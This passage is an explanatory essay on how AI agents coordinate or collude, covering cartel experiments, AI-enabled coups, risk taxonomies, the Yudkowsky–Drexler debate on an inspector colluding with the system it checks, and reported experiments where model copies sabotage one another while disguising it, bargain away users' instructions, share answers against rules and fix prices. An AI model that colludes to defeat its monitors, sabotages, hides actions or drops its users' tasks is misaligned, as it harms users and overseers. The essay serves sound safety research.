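When firms have unequal market shares, the smallest has the most to gain from cheating, and the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − *s*, where *s* is the smallest firm's share. If one of two firms has only 10 per cent of the market, they need a discount factor of at least 0.9, the same as ten equal firms. Ivaldi and colleagues add that unequal shares usually reflect deeper differences in costs or products, which themselves make collusion harder. They also stress that the theory shows when collusion could last but is little help in predicting whether a particular group of firms will collude.

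In an experiment reported in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), students played competing firms. In each round, 300 simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm, provided its price was no more than 100. Production cost nothing, so full competition would push the price down to about zero. The students could not communicate at first, but later could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

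| Firms | Discount factor needed | Average price without messages | Average price with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

When the students couldn't communicate, the number of firms greatly affected prices, and only pairs kept them well above cost. The number still mattered when students could send messages, but eight firms with messages kept prices about as high as two firms without them. After the twentieth round, the game continued each time with probability 5/6. If that counts as the discount factor, six firms could just sustain collusion under the formula, but eight should not have been able to.

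Past communication also affected prices. In some four-firm markets, the students could exchange messages in the first part of the experiment but not in the second. Their average price in the second part was 67, compared with 6 in four-firm markets where students had not yet exchanged messages. Both sets of markets had the same number of firms and no communication at the time, so only their history explains the difference.

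In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) repeated the test in a market where firms choose how much to produce, and the effect of numbers was weaker still. When firms could not exchange messages, only pairs held their output below the competitive level. Once they could, groups of two, four and six all came close to the output that would maximize their joint profit, and group size made no significant difference.

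Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the results differed because one firm's cheating in the earlier game left every other firm with nothing for that round, while cheating in the later game did less damage. If they are right, the number of actors still matters even when they can talk, provided that one defector can ruin the plan for everyone. A conspiracy of twenty that can survive one member's defection may be more stable than a conspiracy of four that can't.

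Studies of real cartels have found no clear relation between the number of firms and the likelihood of a cartel, but the number may still matter. Firms in a small group may be able to keep prices high without communicating, so they gain little from an illegal meeting. In the 2012 experiment, messages raised the price by 43 for pairs and by 75 for groups of four. A regulator who looked only for secret meetings could therefore miss collusion in the smallest groups. The players in the experiment were all people, and researchers have had to run separate pricing experiments to learn how AI agents behave.

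### Plots that need many helpers

The need for many people's cooperation can also protect against a would-be dictator, who cannot arrest a parliament, guard the television stations and run the ministries alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that this need has checked seizures of power, and that AI may remove it. A plotter who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems would have fewer people to persuade.

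This check could be strong even if each person is unlikely to refuse. Suppose a coup needs the help of 500 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody refuses is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI systems reduce the number of people needed to ten, each still with a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the probability rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

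This is a good argument for counting people, but not quite for Critch and Krueger's four cells, because the soldiers are neither principals nor AI systems. A plotter with ten AI systems and 500 human helpers falls in the same single/multi cell as a plotter with 510 AI systems and no human helpers. To capture this danger, a headcount would also have to include the people whose consent a plan requires.

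Someone who prefers to count blocs would question the assumption that the 500 decide independently. If they all follow one colonel, and the colonel has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the coup has a 99 per cent chance of going ahead. Fear can have the same effect, as with the officials who all want a dictator gone but are afraid to move first. So 500 helpers may provide almost no protection or a great deal, depending on how many of them would make up their own minds. The same is true of AI systems. If 500 copies of a program that obeys the plotter replace 500 soldiers, the number of helpers stays the same, but none of them would refuse.

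The reply rebuts only part of the argument. A group can contain at most as many independent decisions as it has members, so a group of 500 people can contain far more than a group of three. A state that wants a plot to depend on many people's willingness must therefore first ensure that the plot requires many people.

It is also unclear whether a plotter and a seemingly obedient army of AI systems would remain one bloc. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who seizes power this way must trust the systems and cannot easily use other people to control them. If the systems have goals of their own, the attempted coup makes it much easier for them to take power. The plotter no longer needs human soldiers, who would otherwise have been the ones to stop the systems.

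### Strength in numbers

The number of people or systems in a bloc also helps determine what the bloc can do. This matters in arguments about whether AI systems could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people.

Suppose an AI system can do any intellectual work that a person can do at a computer, that training it takes 10³⁰ basic calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years, which is equivalent to running more than 300 million copies for a year each. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would amount to about 6 per cent of the human workforce.

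The two starting figures are assumptions, and either could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred or more. A company that had rented its computers for the training would have to pay as much again to run the copies. But the copies could earn money, which their owner could spend on running more of them.

If hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers turned against humanity, the danger would be serious even if none of them was a genius. They could do research, break into computer systems and hire people to act for them in the physical world. Ten AI workers with the same abilities and hostility would be a much smaller problem. A classification that recorded both cases only as "one hostile bloc" would leave out most of what a government needed to know.

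However, the argument works only if the copies coordinate. If 300 million copies are each filling in a different household's tax return, and each would refuse to join an attack, they are no more an army than 300 million accountants would be. The risk depends on the size of the largest group that would act together against people, and the total number of copies only sets an upper limit on that size.

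Whether competition between AI developers would help depends on the same assumption. If many companies and governments have powerful AI systems, each might hope that its own systems would protect it from everyone else's. That hope is reasonable if the systems stay loyal to their different owners, but not if they side with one another against all of the owners, because spreading them more widely would then only put members of the same group in more places.

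The same condition applies to human numbers. In this example, working-age people outnumber the copies by about sixteen to one, and almost all of them would have a strong reason to resist. But the peoples the conquistadors subdued had a far larger numerical advantage and did not unite.

### Counting before deployment

Despite its limits, a headcount is practical because people can often make one in advance. A company about to deploy AI agents can usually find out how many it will run and who will be able to give them instructions. In discussing who should vote on a risky project, Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that the agents able to carry it out would in many cases be relatively easy to identify. People would have to predict whether those agents would act together, because no records show it.

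A count can set an upper limit on some risks even when nothing is known about coordination. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leaking customer data on a given day. The chance that at least one agent leaks is never greater than the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most one in a thousand, however the agents' behaviour is related.

How often harms that need several agents can occur is also limited. Suppose a sabotage needs 100 of the 1,000 agents, and each again has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing on a given day. The average number of willing agents is then 0.001 a day. Days with 100 or more willing agents can't occur more than once in 100,000 days, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.001. The company can work this out without knowing anything about the agents' goals or communication channels.

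The ceiling depends on the individual chances, and contact between the agents could change these, as it could at the bank. The ceiling is reliable only if the one-in-a-million figure describes how each agent will behave around the others, not just how it behaves when tested alone.

The count can also be wrong. AI agents can start further agents, and Critch and Krueger warn that a simple shutdown procedure might fail against a powerful system that first makes working copies of itself. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some parties are unable to carry out a risky project only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. A count of those able to act today omits these parties, though some of them could become able to act if they changed their minds.

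## Classifying by shared goals and by whether cooperation is wanted

Suppose two self-driving cars agree to pull over to the same side for an ambulance, and two petrol stations' pricing programs settle on the same high price. Each case involves two owners and two AI systems that act as one bloc, so counting actors or blocs doesn't distinguish the two cases. They differ because people want the cars to cooperate and the petrol stations to compete.

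Hammond and colleagues build their classification on this difference and on whether the agents have the same goals.

| Agents' goals | People want cooperation, but the agents fail to cooperate | People do not want cooperation, but the agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Different but overlapping | Conflict | Collusion |

They leave out cases where people want cooperation between agents with completely opposed goals, because one agent could then gain only at another's expense.

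### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fall short of the best result they could have reached together. Hammond and colleagues use "the same goal" to mean identical preferences about outcomes. Two runners who both want the only gold medal don't have the same goal in this sense, because each prefers a different winner. People rarely share a goal so completely, since even teammates may each hope to score the winning point. AI agents can do so more easily, for example when one company sets several of them to work on one task. An example of miscoordination is the cars that blocked an emergency vehicle because their makers had trained them on different countries' conventions.

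Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly competing goals end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Wars and lawsuits usually fit this description, and so does overfishing. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one diner, but if everyone's assistant did it, restaurants would turn people away while their tables stood empty.

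Under this definition, mutual cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as conflict, because both players would be better off if both cooperated. Oddly, cheating by only one player does not count, because the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, where any change would leave the cheater worse off. Hammond and colleagues list extortion as a form of conflict, but if the victim pays without resisting, that outcome may also be on the frontier. The definition would need some standard of fairness as well as efficiency to cover such cases reliably.

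Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because simple programs may not intend to collude and existing laws may not cover what they do. Their main example comes from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. The algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, according to the 2020 version of a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the 2024 version and gives a rise of about 36 per cent for markets with two or three stations.

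The three categories do not cover every failure. Hammond and colleagues place several of their own case studies, including the 2010 flash crash, in none of them. Some harms come from agents' weaknesses or from how their actions combine, and have little to do with their goals.

### Seven risk factors

To deal with such cases, and to explain how the three failures come about, Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors.

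| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, and may gain by hiding them | A buyer who cannot trust the seller turns down a used car that is in fact sound |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of a whole network | Errors build up in a news article as AI systems rewrite it again and again |
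| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour harmful traits | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and these turn out to be the aggressive ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Trading programs react to one another's sales and deepen a market crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | The Soviet Union built a system to ensure nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated |
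| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate programs for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and making chemicals together design a poison |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new weaknesses and new means of attack | Many agents attack one target as a swarm |

These factors are largely independent of the agents' goals. Missing information can make teammates miscoordinate or push rivals into a conflict both would rather avoid. Several factors can contribute to one failure. A dispute might begin because each side misjudges the other's strength, escalate because each reacts to the other's moves, and continue because neither trusts the other to keep a truce.

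Information and commitment also help determine agents' capacity to coordinate, so someone who counts blocs would examine some of the same factors. Hammond and colleagues differ in treating commitment as a source of danger both when agents lack it and when they have it.

### Too little coordination and too much

A single scale of coordination capacity, on which risk rises as AI agents become better at acting together, could not replace the three categories. It would give a high score to the petrol stations that overcharge motorists but a low score to the cars that block an ambulance, even though the cars cause harm because they coordinate badly. Aiming for a moderate level of coordination would not help either, since the cars should coordinate as well as possible and the stations should not coordinate their prices at all.

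The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the problem. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to reduce pollution. Each saves money by leaving the work to the other, but both do better if both act. Now suppose two petrol stations are deciding whether to keep prices high. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does. The players' payoffs can be the same in both cases, and a binding promise would secure cooperation in both. Cooperation is good in the first case and bad in the second because of its effect on people who are not players, such as the motorists who buy the petrol.

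The skills that help agents cooperate can do harm as well as good. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It would let an AI agent convincingly promise to erase private data after using it. It would also make ransomware more effective, because victims are more likely to pay a hacker who can guarantee to restore their files. Similarly, an agent can build a reputation by keeping promises or by carrying out threats.

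Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

An analyst who counts blocs can also note whether each bloc is welcome, but would then be using Hammond and colleagues' second criterion. Their scheme leaves out some things that the other two record. It puts two colluding agents in the same category as two million, although the larger group could do far more damage. The scheme also names the failures, but to predict which will occur, an analyst still has to judge whether the agents are able to cooperate.

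The scheme still requires some counting. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so an analyst must first decide whether more than one system is involved. If two copies of a program get in each other's way, an analyst will call it miscoordination if they count the copies as two agents, and a malfunction if they count them as one system.

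### Whose wishes count

Classifying cooperation as unwanted requires deciding whose wishes matter. This is easy when an AI agent that checks invoices colludes with the agent that writes them, because the company that owns both is also the victim, but it is harder when collusion benefits the owners.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case of this kind. Several large businesses sell the same types of goods in an online marketplace, and each tells its AI agent to maximise profit margin. Nobody tells the agents to collude, and the marketplace forbids it. But each agent learns that its rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level.

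Some invented figures show who gains and who loses. Suppose two sellers pay £15 for each kettle and give the marketplace a tenth of the selling price. At £20, 100 customers a week buy a kettle, but at £30 only 80 do.

| Party | Weekly result at £20 | Weekly result at £30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller | £150 profit | £480 profit | £330 gain |
| Marketplace | £200 commission | £240 commission | £40 gain |
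| Customers | 100 buy a kettle | 80 buy a kettle | Loss of at least £800 |

The customers lose at least £800 because 80 of them each pay £10 more. The other 20 also lose, since they go without a kettle they would have bought at £20.

For the sellers, a price of £30 is not a failure. If only their interests counted, the £20 price would be the failure, because both sellers could do better. Ordinary price competition would then be a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition. It is not a conflict if the customers' interests count too, because a higher price would make the customers worse off.

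Researchers have proposed several ways to decide. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lets the platform's operator define which actions are harmful, regardless of how the agents themselves measure being better or worse off. This is practical because it names someone who can decide, but in the kettle example the operator earns more when prices are high. The operator might still object for fear of losing customers to other sites, but its interests differ from its customers'.

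An operator could take part in the collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. They don't need to agree to do this, and a test based on whether the platform wants the cooperation would miss it.

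*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* relies on rules instead. It defines algorithmic collusion as coordination that benefits the agents but violates their owners' shared agreement. Looking up what an agreement prohibits is easier than finding out what everyone wants. But the sellers and the marketplace may have written the agreement without consulting any customers, and the owners of agents that meet on the open internet may have no shared agreement. The law is another possible standard, though Hammond and colleagues warn that some harmful cooperation between AI systems may currently be legal.

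Another option is to object to any cooperation that leaves outsiders worse off. This would protect the customers, but it would also condemn two small firms that jointly develop a better kettle and take business from a third. Workers who bargain together also raise the price somebody else pays, and many countries allow this while forbidding companies to fix prices.

The person in charge cannot always have the final say either. A dictator whose officials want a change of government does not want them to cooperate, but few other people would call their cooperation a failure. Any use of the category depends on a view about whose interests deserve protection, so people who agree on all the facts of a case may still disagree about whether it is collusion.

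### The boundary problem

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and also for the difficulty of telling coordination from mere correlation.

Better records or experiments might settle whether two agents responded to each other, but even a complete record of every message would not settle whether their cooperation was harmful, because that depends partly on values.

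The same behaviour can also be useful and harmful at once. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies publicly announced future price rises. Such announcements might help customers plan, but they also let each company signal its intentions to its competitors. The European Commission made the companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them. Delivery companies' AI agents could similarly exchange information about their routes to avoid sending two half-empty vans to the same street, but they could also use that information to divide customers between them, much as simulated sellers divided up markets in experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

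Idowu and colleagues doubt that any universal threshold can separate good cooperation from bad. They suggest that each field may need its own baseline for how agents behave when they are competing properly. For petrol prices, an investigator can look at the years before stations adopted algorithms. A market where AI agents have traded from the start may have no such period.

Penalties based on a poor baseline can fall on the wrong agents. Idowu and colleagues report a simulation in which Chica and colleagues penalised pricing programs for charging more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. In a real market, however, the same rule would penalise a company that charged more than average because its product was better.

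Penalties that are too harsh may also deter agents from legitimate cooperation, while weak ones let harmful collusion continue. Idowu and colleagues survey possible remedies but do not test them or offer a formula for the right balance.

### What later frameworks count

Multi-agent risks are still a small part of the literature on AI risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It has a separate category for multi-agent risks, but they appear in only 7 per cent of the frameworks.

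The repository also classifies risks by their causes, but this classification has no separate category for groups of AI systems. It records whether the cause was a human, an AI system or "other", whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. "Other" covers interactions between humans and AI, as well as unclear cases. Colluding pricing agents would presumably go under "AI", as would a single chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the classification records the kind of actor and not the number of actors or groups.

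The intention label is also hard to apply to the kettle sellers. Slattery and colleagues treat a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. When planning, the agents may predict that prices will stay high, while the sellers who set the goal do not expect this.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government and which appeared in August 2026, makes more use of Hammond and colleagues' categories. Its main concern is what happens when AI agents deal with agents from other organisations. It distinguishes three tiers according to the rules that the agents have in common:

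- Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules.
- In open environments, no central authority governs the agents.

Miscoordination appears in the first tier, for example when a travel assistant leaves out the departure city and the booking agent guesses wrongly. The second tier adds "strategic and incentive failures", which include deceptive bargaining, overuse of shared resources and algorithmic collusion. Hammond and colleagues would call deceptive bargaining and overuse conflict, but the Australian framework groups them with collusion because all three arise when agents work for organisations with different interests.

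As a result, algorithmic collusion in the framework requires agents with different principals. This excludes the invoice writer and checker that conspire against their common owner, although a separate entry on "coordinated deception" includes agents that cover for each other.

The framework still relies on counting. It treats every running instance of a model as a separate agent, even when many instances share the same design. Its tiers depend on whether one organisation, several or none governs the whole system, so a deployment can change tier without its owner changing anything. For example, if a company builds a customer-service agent to talk to people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

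The framework defines an organisation as any unit of governing authority, which could be a business, a division or a single team. Two departments of one company may count as two organisations if their interests diverge. As with Critch and Krueger's rule for counting institutions, an analyst has to judge how united a company is before counting the organisations in it.

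## Whether AI systems built alike act together

A company that runs a thousand instances of one AI model could count them as a thousand agents or as one bloc. The right count depends on whether the instances would act together. Some people who study AI risk expect even AI systems from rival makers to join forces against people. Others doubt that copies of a single model would, since each copy has its own task and information.

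The answer matters for a common safety proposal, which is to have one AI system check another's work, as in the invoice example.

### A bargain between a designer and its inspector

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that such checks will stop working once AI systems are capable enough. In his example, one system designs molecular machines and another inspects the designs for danger. The designer's hidden goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets its design through. If the inspector can verify this commitment by studying the designer's program, it gains more by accepting the deal than by raising the alarm.

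People could not join such a bargain because they cannot reason reliably about the programs of superintelligences, which are AI systems far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky expects that in a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences, all with different goals, the superintelligences would cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

The argument applies even to systems that are different and don't share a goal, as long as they have something to gain and can make promises that the other side can verify. Suppose the inspector values the whole universe at 1. Let *p* be the probability that the plot succeeds, *q* the probability that the designer then keeps its promise, and *r* what the inspector gets for raising the alarm. Taking part is worth *pq*/2, so the inspector joins if *pq*/2 is greater than *r*. The ability to read programs is a reason to expect *q* to be close to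 1, but the plot is still unattractive if *p* is low enough or *r* high enough.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligence. One condition is having many inspectors, any of which can expose a plot. This helps only if the inspectors decide independently, since ten copies of one inspector might all stay silent together. Drexler therefore wants the inspectors to differ in their training, information and tasks, and to have opposed aims, such as finding fault with one another's answers. He would also limit the messages between them and have each system answer every question with no memory of earlier ones.

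Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would not collude, so an example of two systems that would collude does not refute him. People on Yudkowsky's side reply that systems weak enough to be kept from colluding would be too weak to protect anybody from a stronger system that someone else builds a few months later. People on Drexler's side think that systems with narrow tasks could do a great deal in those months, for example by designing and testing defences. The two sides disagree about how useful AI systems can be before they become able to collude.

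Other sceptics think a single coalition is unlikely even if nobody designs AI systems to prevent one. Rival companies train separate models and then adapt them to different uses, so AI systems will probably have different goals. Even copies of one model could have different goals if each aims at its own survival, just as two runners have different goals when each wants to win the same gold medal. These sceptics also expect the ability to coordinate to grow gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond.

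Different goals alone would not prevent the bargain in Yudkowsky's example. The designer and the inspector already disagree about how the universe should be used, but each does better with half of it than with none. A stronger reply from the sceptics is that an AI system might do well enough by trading with people under existing laws to prefer that to a fight that would be risky and use many resources. This would raise *r* in the formula. It is uncertain how long *r* would stay high, because the gains from trade might look small to a system that was sure of winning.

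### What a copy can infer about another copy

Game theory can predict how players will behave only after someone decides who the players are. A person playing chess alone cannot set a trap, because they know both sides' plans. Two copies of an AI model may be in a partly similar position, since each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. They might then act together without communicating or agreeing to do so.

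In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner loses 0.5. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability *s* that its copy will make the same choice as it does. The expected payoff from cooperating is *s* − 0.5(1 − *s*), or 1.5*s* − 0.5, and the expected payoff from defecting is 1.5(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better if *s* is more than two thirds.

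This calculation treats the player's own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, an approach called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that the player cannot change what the copy does, and that defecting yields 0.5 more whatever the copy does. Two copies that follow evidential decision theory will both cooperate and two that follow causal decision theory will both defect, so being alike leads copies to make the same choice, but not necessarily the one that is best for them.

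*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

Anthropic tested its own models and does not report running the same tests on other developers' models. The experiments can therefore show what copies of one model and closely related models do together, but not whether a group of models from different developers would have done the same.

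### Three copies with incompatible tasks

In another of these experiments, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any information about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

The copies of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, sometimes disguising what they were doing. Some episodes ended when one copy locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the copies agreed on a truce, and in many of these they apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

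The results depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5, one of the most capable, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not end. Mythos 5 and its predecessor sometimes locked the other copies out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the copies more peaceful.

The sabotage is good evidence against counting copies of a model as one bloc merely because they are copies. The copies had identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but their goals came from their instructions. A one-word difference in their tasks was enough to make them work against one another, and rival companies' models differ by much more than that.

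The truces show coordination, because each copy changed its behaviour in response to the others and relied on them to do the same. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. The contest resembles Yudkowsky's bargain on a small scale, because agents with conflicting goals found a settlement that all of them would honour. Users might be glad that the sabotage had stopped or annoyed that an agent had bargained away their instructions.

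### The same choice without any adjustment

Thirty agents running on the same model came online together to build a computer game. Each had to name its own branch, a separate line of work on the program's code, and 18 of the 30 chose the same name. The chance that two of these agents picked at random had both chosen that name was 18/30 × 17/29, or about 35 per cent. Anthropic also found that agents in several runs of a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

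These are cases of correlated behaviour. The agents had no reason to choose the same branch name, and different names would have been more convenient. They chose the same one because they had the same training and the same prompt.

Agents that act alike can do serious harm without coordinating. In another test, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They checked the queue about 30 times a second to get their own jobs accepted, and together they overwhelmed it. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, so the remedy in this case would be more coordination.

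Anthropic thinks people's behavior would have varied more, but these tests had no human comparison group. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) provides such a comparison, between simulated agents and the people who took part in an earlier cooperation experiment. Cooperation levels varied less among the agents than among the people, and this held for more than one model.

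Agents that make similar choices may be taking one another into account. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates "primary" monoculture, the similarity that AI systems show without a reason to match, from "strategic" monoculture, which arises when they have one. One way to tell these apart is to reward agents for matching in one case and for differing in another. Agents that match in the first case and differ in the second are taking one another into account, while agents that match in both probably do so only because they are alike.

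### Copies that meet on a wiki

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, went further in separating likeness from response. They built a game that imitates two incidents from 2026 in which AI agents exchanged information through places their developers had not meant them to use. One of the incidents was the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

In the game, copies of a model take the same four-question quiz. For each question, half the copies have the answer in their private notes. The rules forbid sharing answers, but all the copies can write on a public wiki. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's note only by guessing the page's exact title. The prompt does not mention that the other players are copies. The researchers measure the percentage of opportunities in which a copy that lacks an answer reads it on another copy's page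 and uses it.

For five models, this collusion rate averaged 17 per cent with two copies, 39 per cent with 16 and 56 per cent with 128. The number of copies can explain most of this rise, without supposing that large groups had learnt to work together. When more copies have the answer, it is more likely that at least one of them has written it under the title that a guesser tries. If that chance is 10 per cent for one copy, it is about 57 per cent for eight copies that choose titles independently.

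Tan and colleagues measured the corresponding chances in pairs of copies and used them to predict the results for larger groups, assuming that copies act independently. For groups of 4, 8 and 16, the predictions were typically within one or two percentage points of the actual results. Shared habits, mainly a tendency to think of the same page titles, were therefore enough to produce the increase. It is unclear from the game whether a copy picks a title because it comes to mind first or because the copy expects others to pick it.

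In larger groups, the copies did respond to one another. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than their behaviour in pairs would predict. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, posted answers more often after reading a page where many others had posted. To check that the page was the cause, the researchers showed pairs of copies a page from a game with 64 copies. The share that posted rose from 20 to 63 per cent, close to the 67 per cent in the large group.

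Mixing models reduced collusion. Two copies of Gemma chose the same title 64 per cent of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did so 30 per cent of the time. One copy of each matched only about 5 per cent of the time. In a large group with equal numbers of both, the chance that two randomly chosen copies match is

¼ × 0.64 + ¼ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.05 ≈ 0.26,

compared with an average of 0.47 for the two models kept apart. All 11 mixtures of these models colluded less than the weighted average of the unmixed groups. A mixed group of eight behaved much like two separate groups of four, because each copy mostly found pages by its own kind.

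As far as the researchers could tell, the copies did not favor their own model. In a further test, three models read notes that they or other models had rewritten. On average, they responded no more strongly to their own notes. Gemma's notes had the greatest influence on nearly every reader.

Some copies did behave differently when told how alike they were. The researchers told some Gemma copies that the other players were instances of the same agent, and told others that the players were copies with the same weights and instructions. Mentioning the shared weights and instructions raised collusion by 18 percentage points in groups of four and 11 in groups of eight, but by less than 5 in groups of 16 or more. This gives limited support to the idea that copies cooperate by reasoning from their likeness. If such reasoning were the whole explanation, group size should matter less. Yet in groups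 of four, telling the copies that there were 64 of them removed most of the effect on how often they posted.

Being alike did not make every model break the rule against colluding. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in force. Without it, they settled on one page title and shared answers in 55 per cent of their opportunities, so they were able to coordinate but did not when told not to. Copies of Qwen3-8B colluded in 62 per cent of their opportunities with the rule in force.

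Across 14 models, the more capable ones did not collude more. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he is concerned with far more capable systems and with bargains that depend on analysing another system's program rather than guessing a page title.

### Working on one project

Agents that share both a model and a goal can still work together badly. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. To add to the game, an agent had to propose a change and get it merged into the main program.

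As the groups grew, the proportion of changes that were merged fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of its changes while also doing real work on shared files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

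Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination. An analyst who had counted each group as one bloc would have identified its goal correctly but misjudged what it could do.

Coordination worked better in a task whose parts depended less on one another. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. The agents could discuss the work on a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, the researchers pointed independent agents at particular sections of the code. Both methods used Mythos Preview.

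| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used (a token is a short piece of text) | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the software | Assigned core sections |

The difference between 266 and 21 exaggerates the benefit of coordination. The group used about four times as many tokens and found roughly half its flaws outside the core sections, where the independent agents were not looking. Within those sections, Anthropic judges the two methods about equally efficient. However, similarity alone would not explain why the group's members made their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, since agents that were merely correlated would have tended to search in the same way.

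Agents running the same model do not have access to one another's knowledge either. In a different test, groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

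### Copies and mixtures in markets

Markets provide the most direct comparisons between copies of one model and mixtures of several. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

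The agreement on minimum prices is clearly coordination. The price matching is harder to interpret, because sellers in a competitive market also match prices, and Anthropic does not report how high the prices were. If the prices stayed well above cost, the agents did better than Fonseca and Normann's students. Among those students, only pairs kept prices well above cost without ever exchanging messages.

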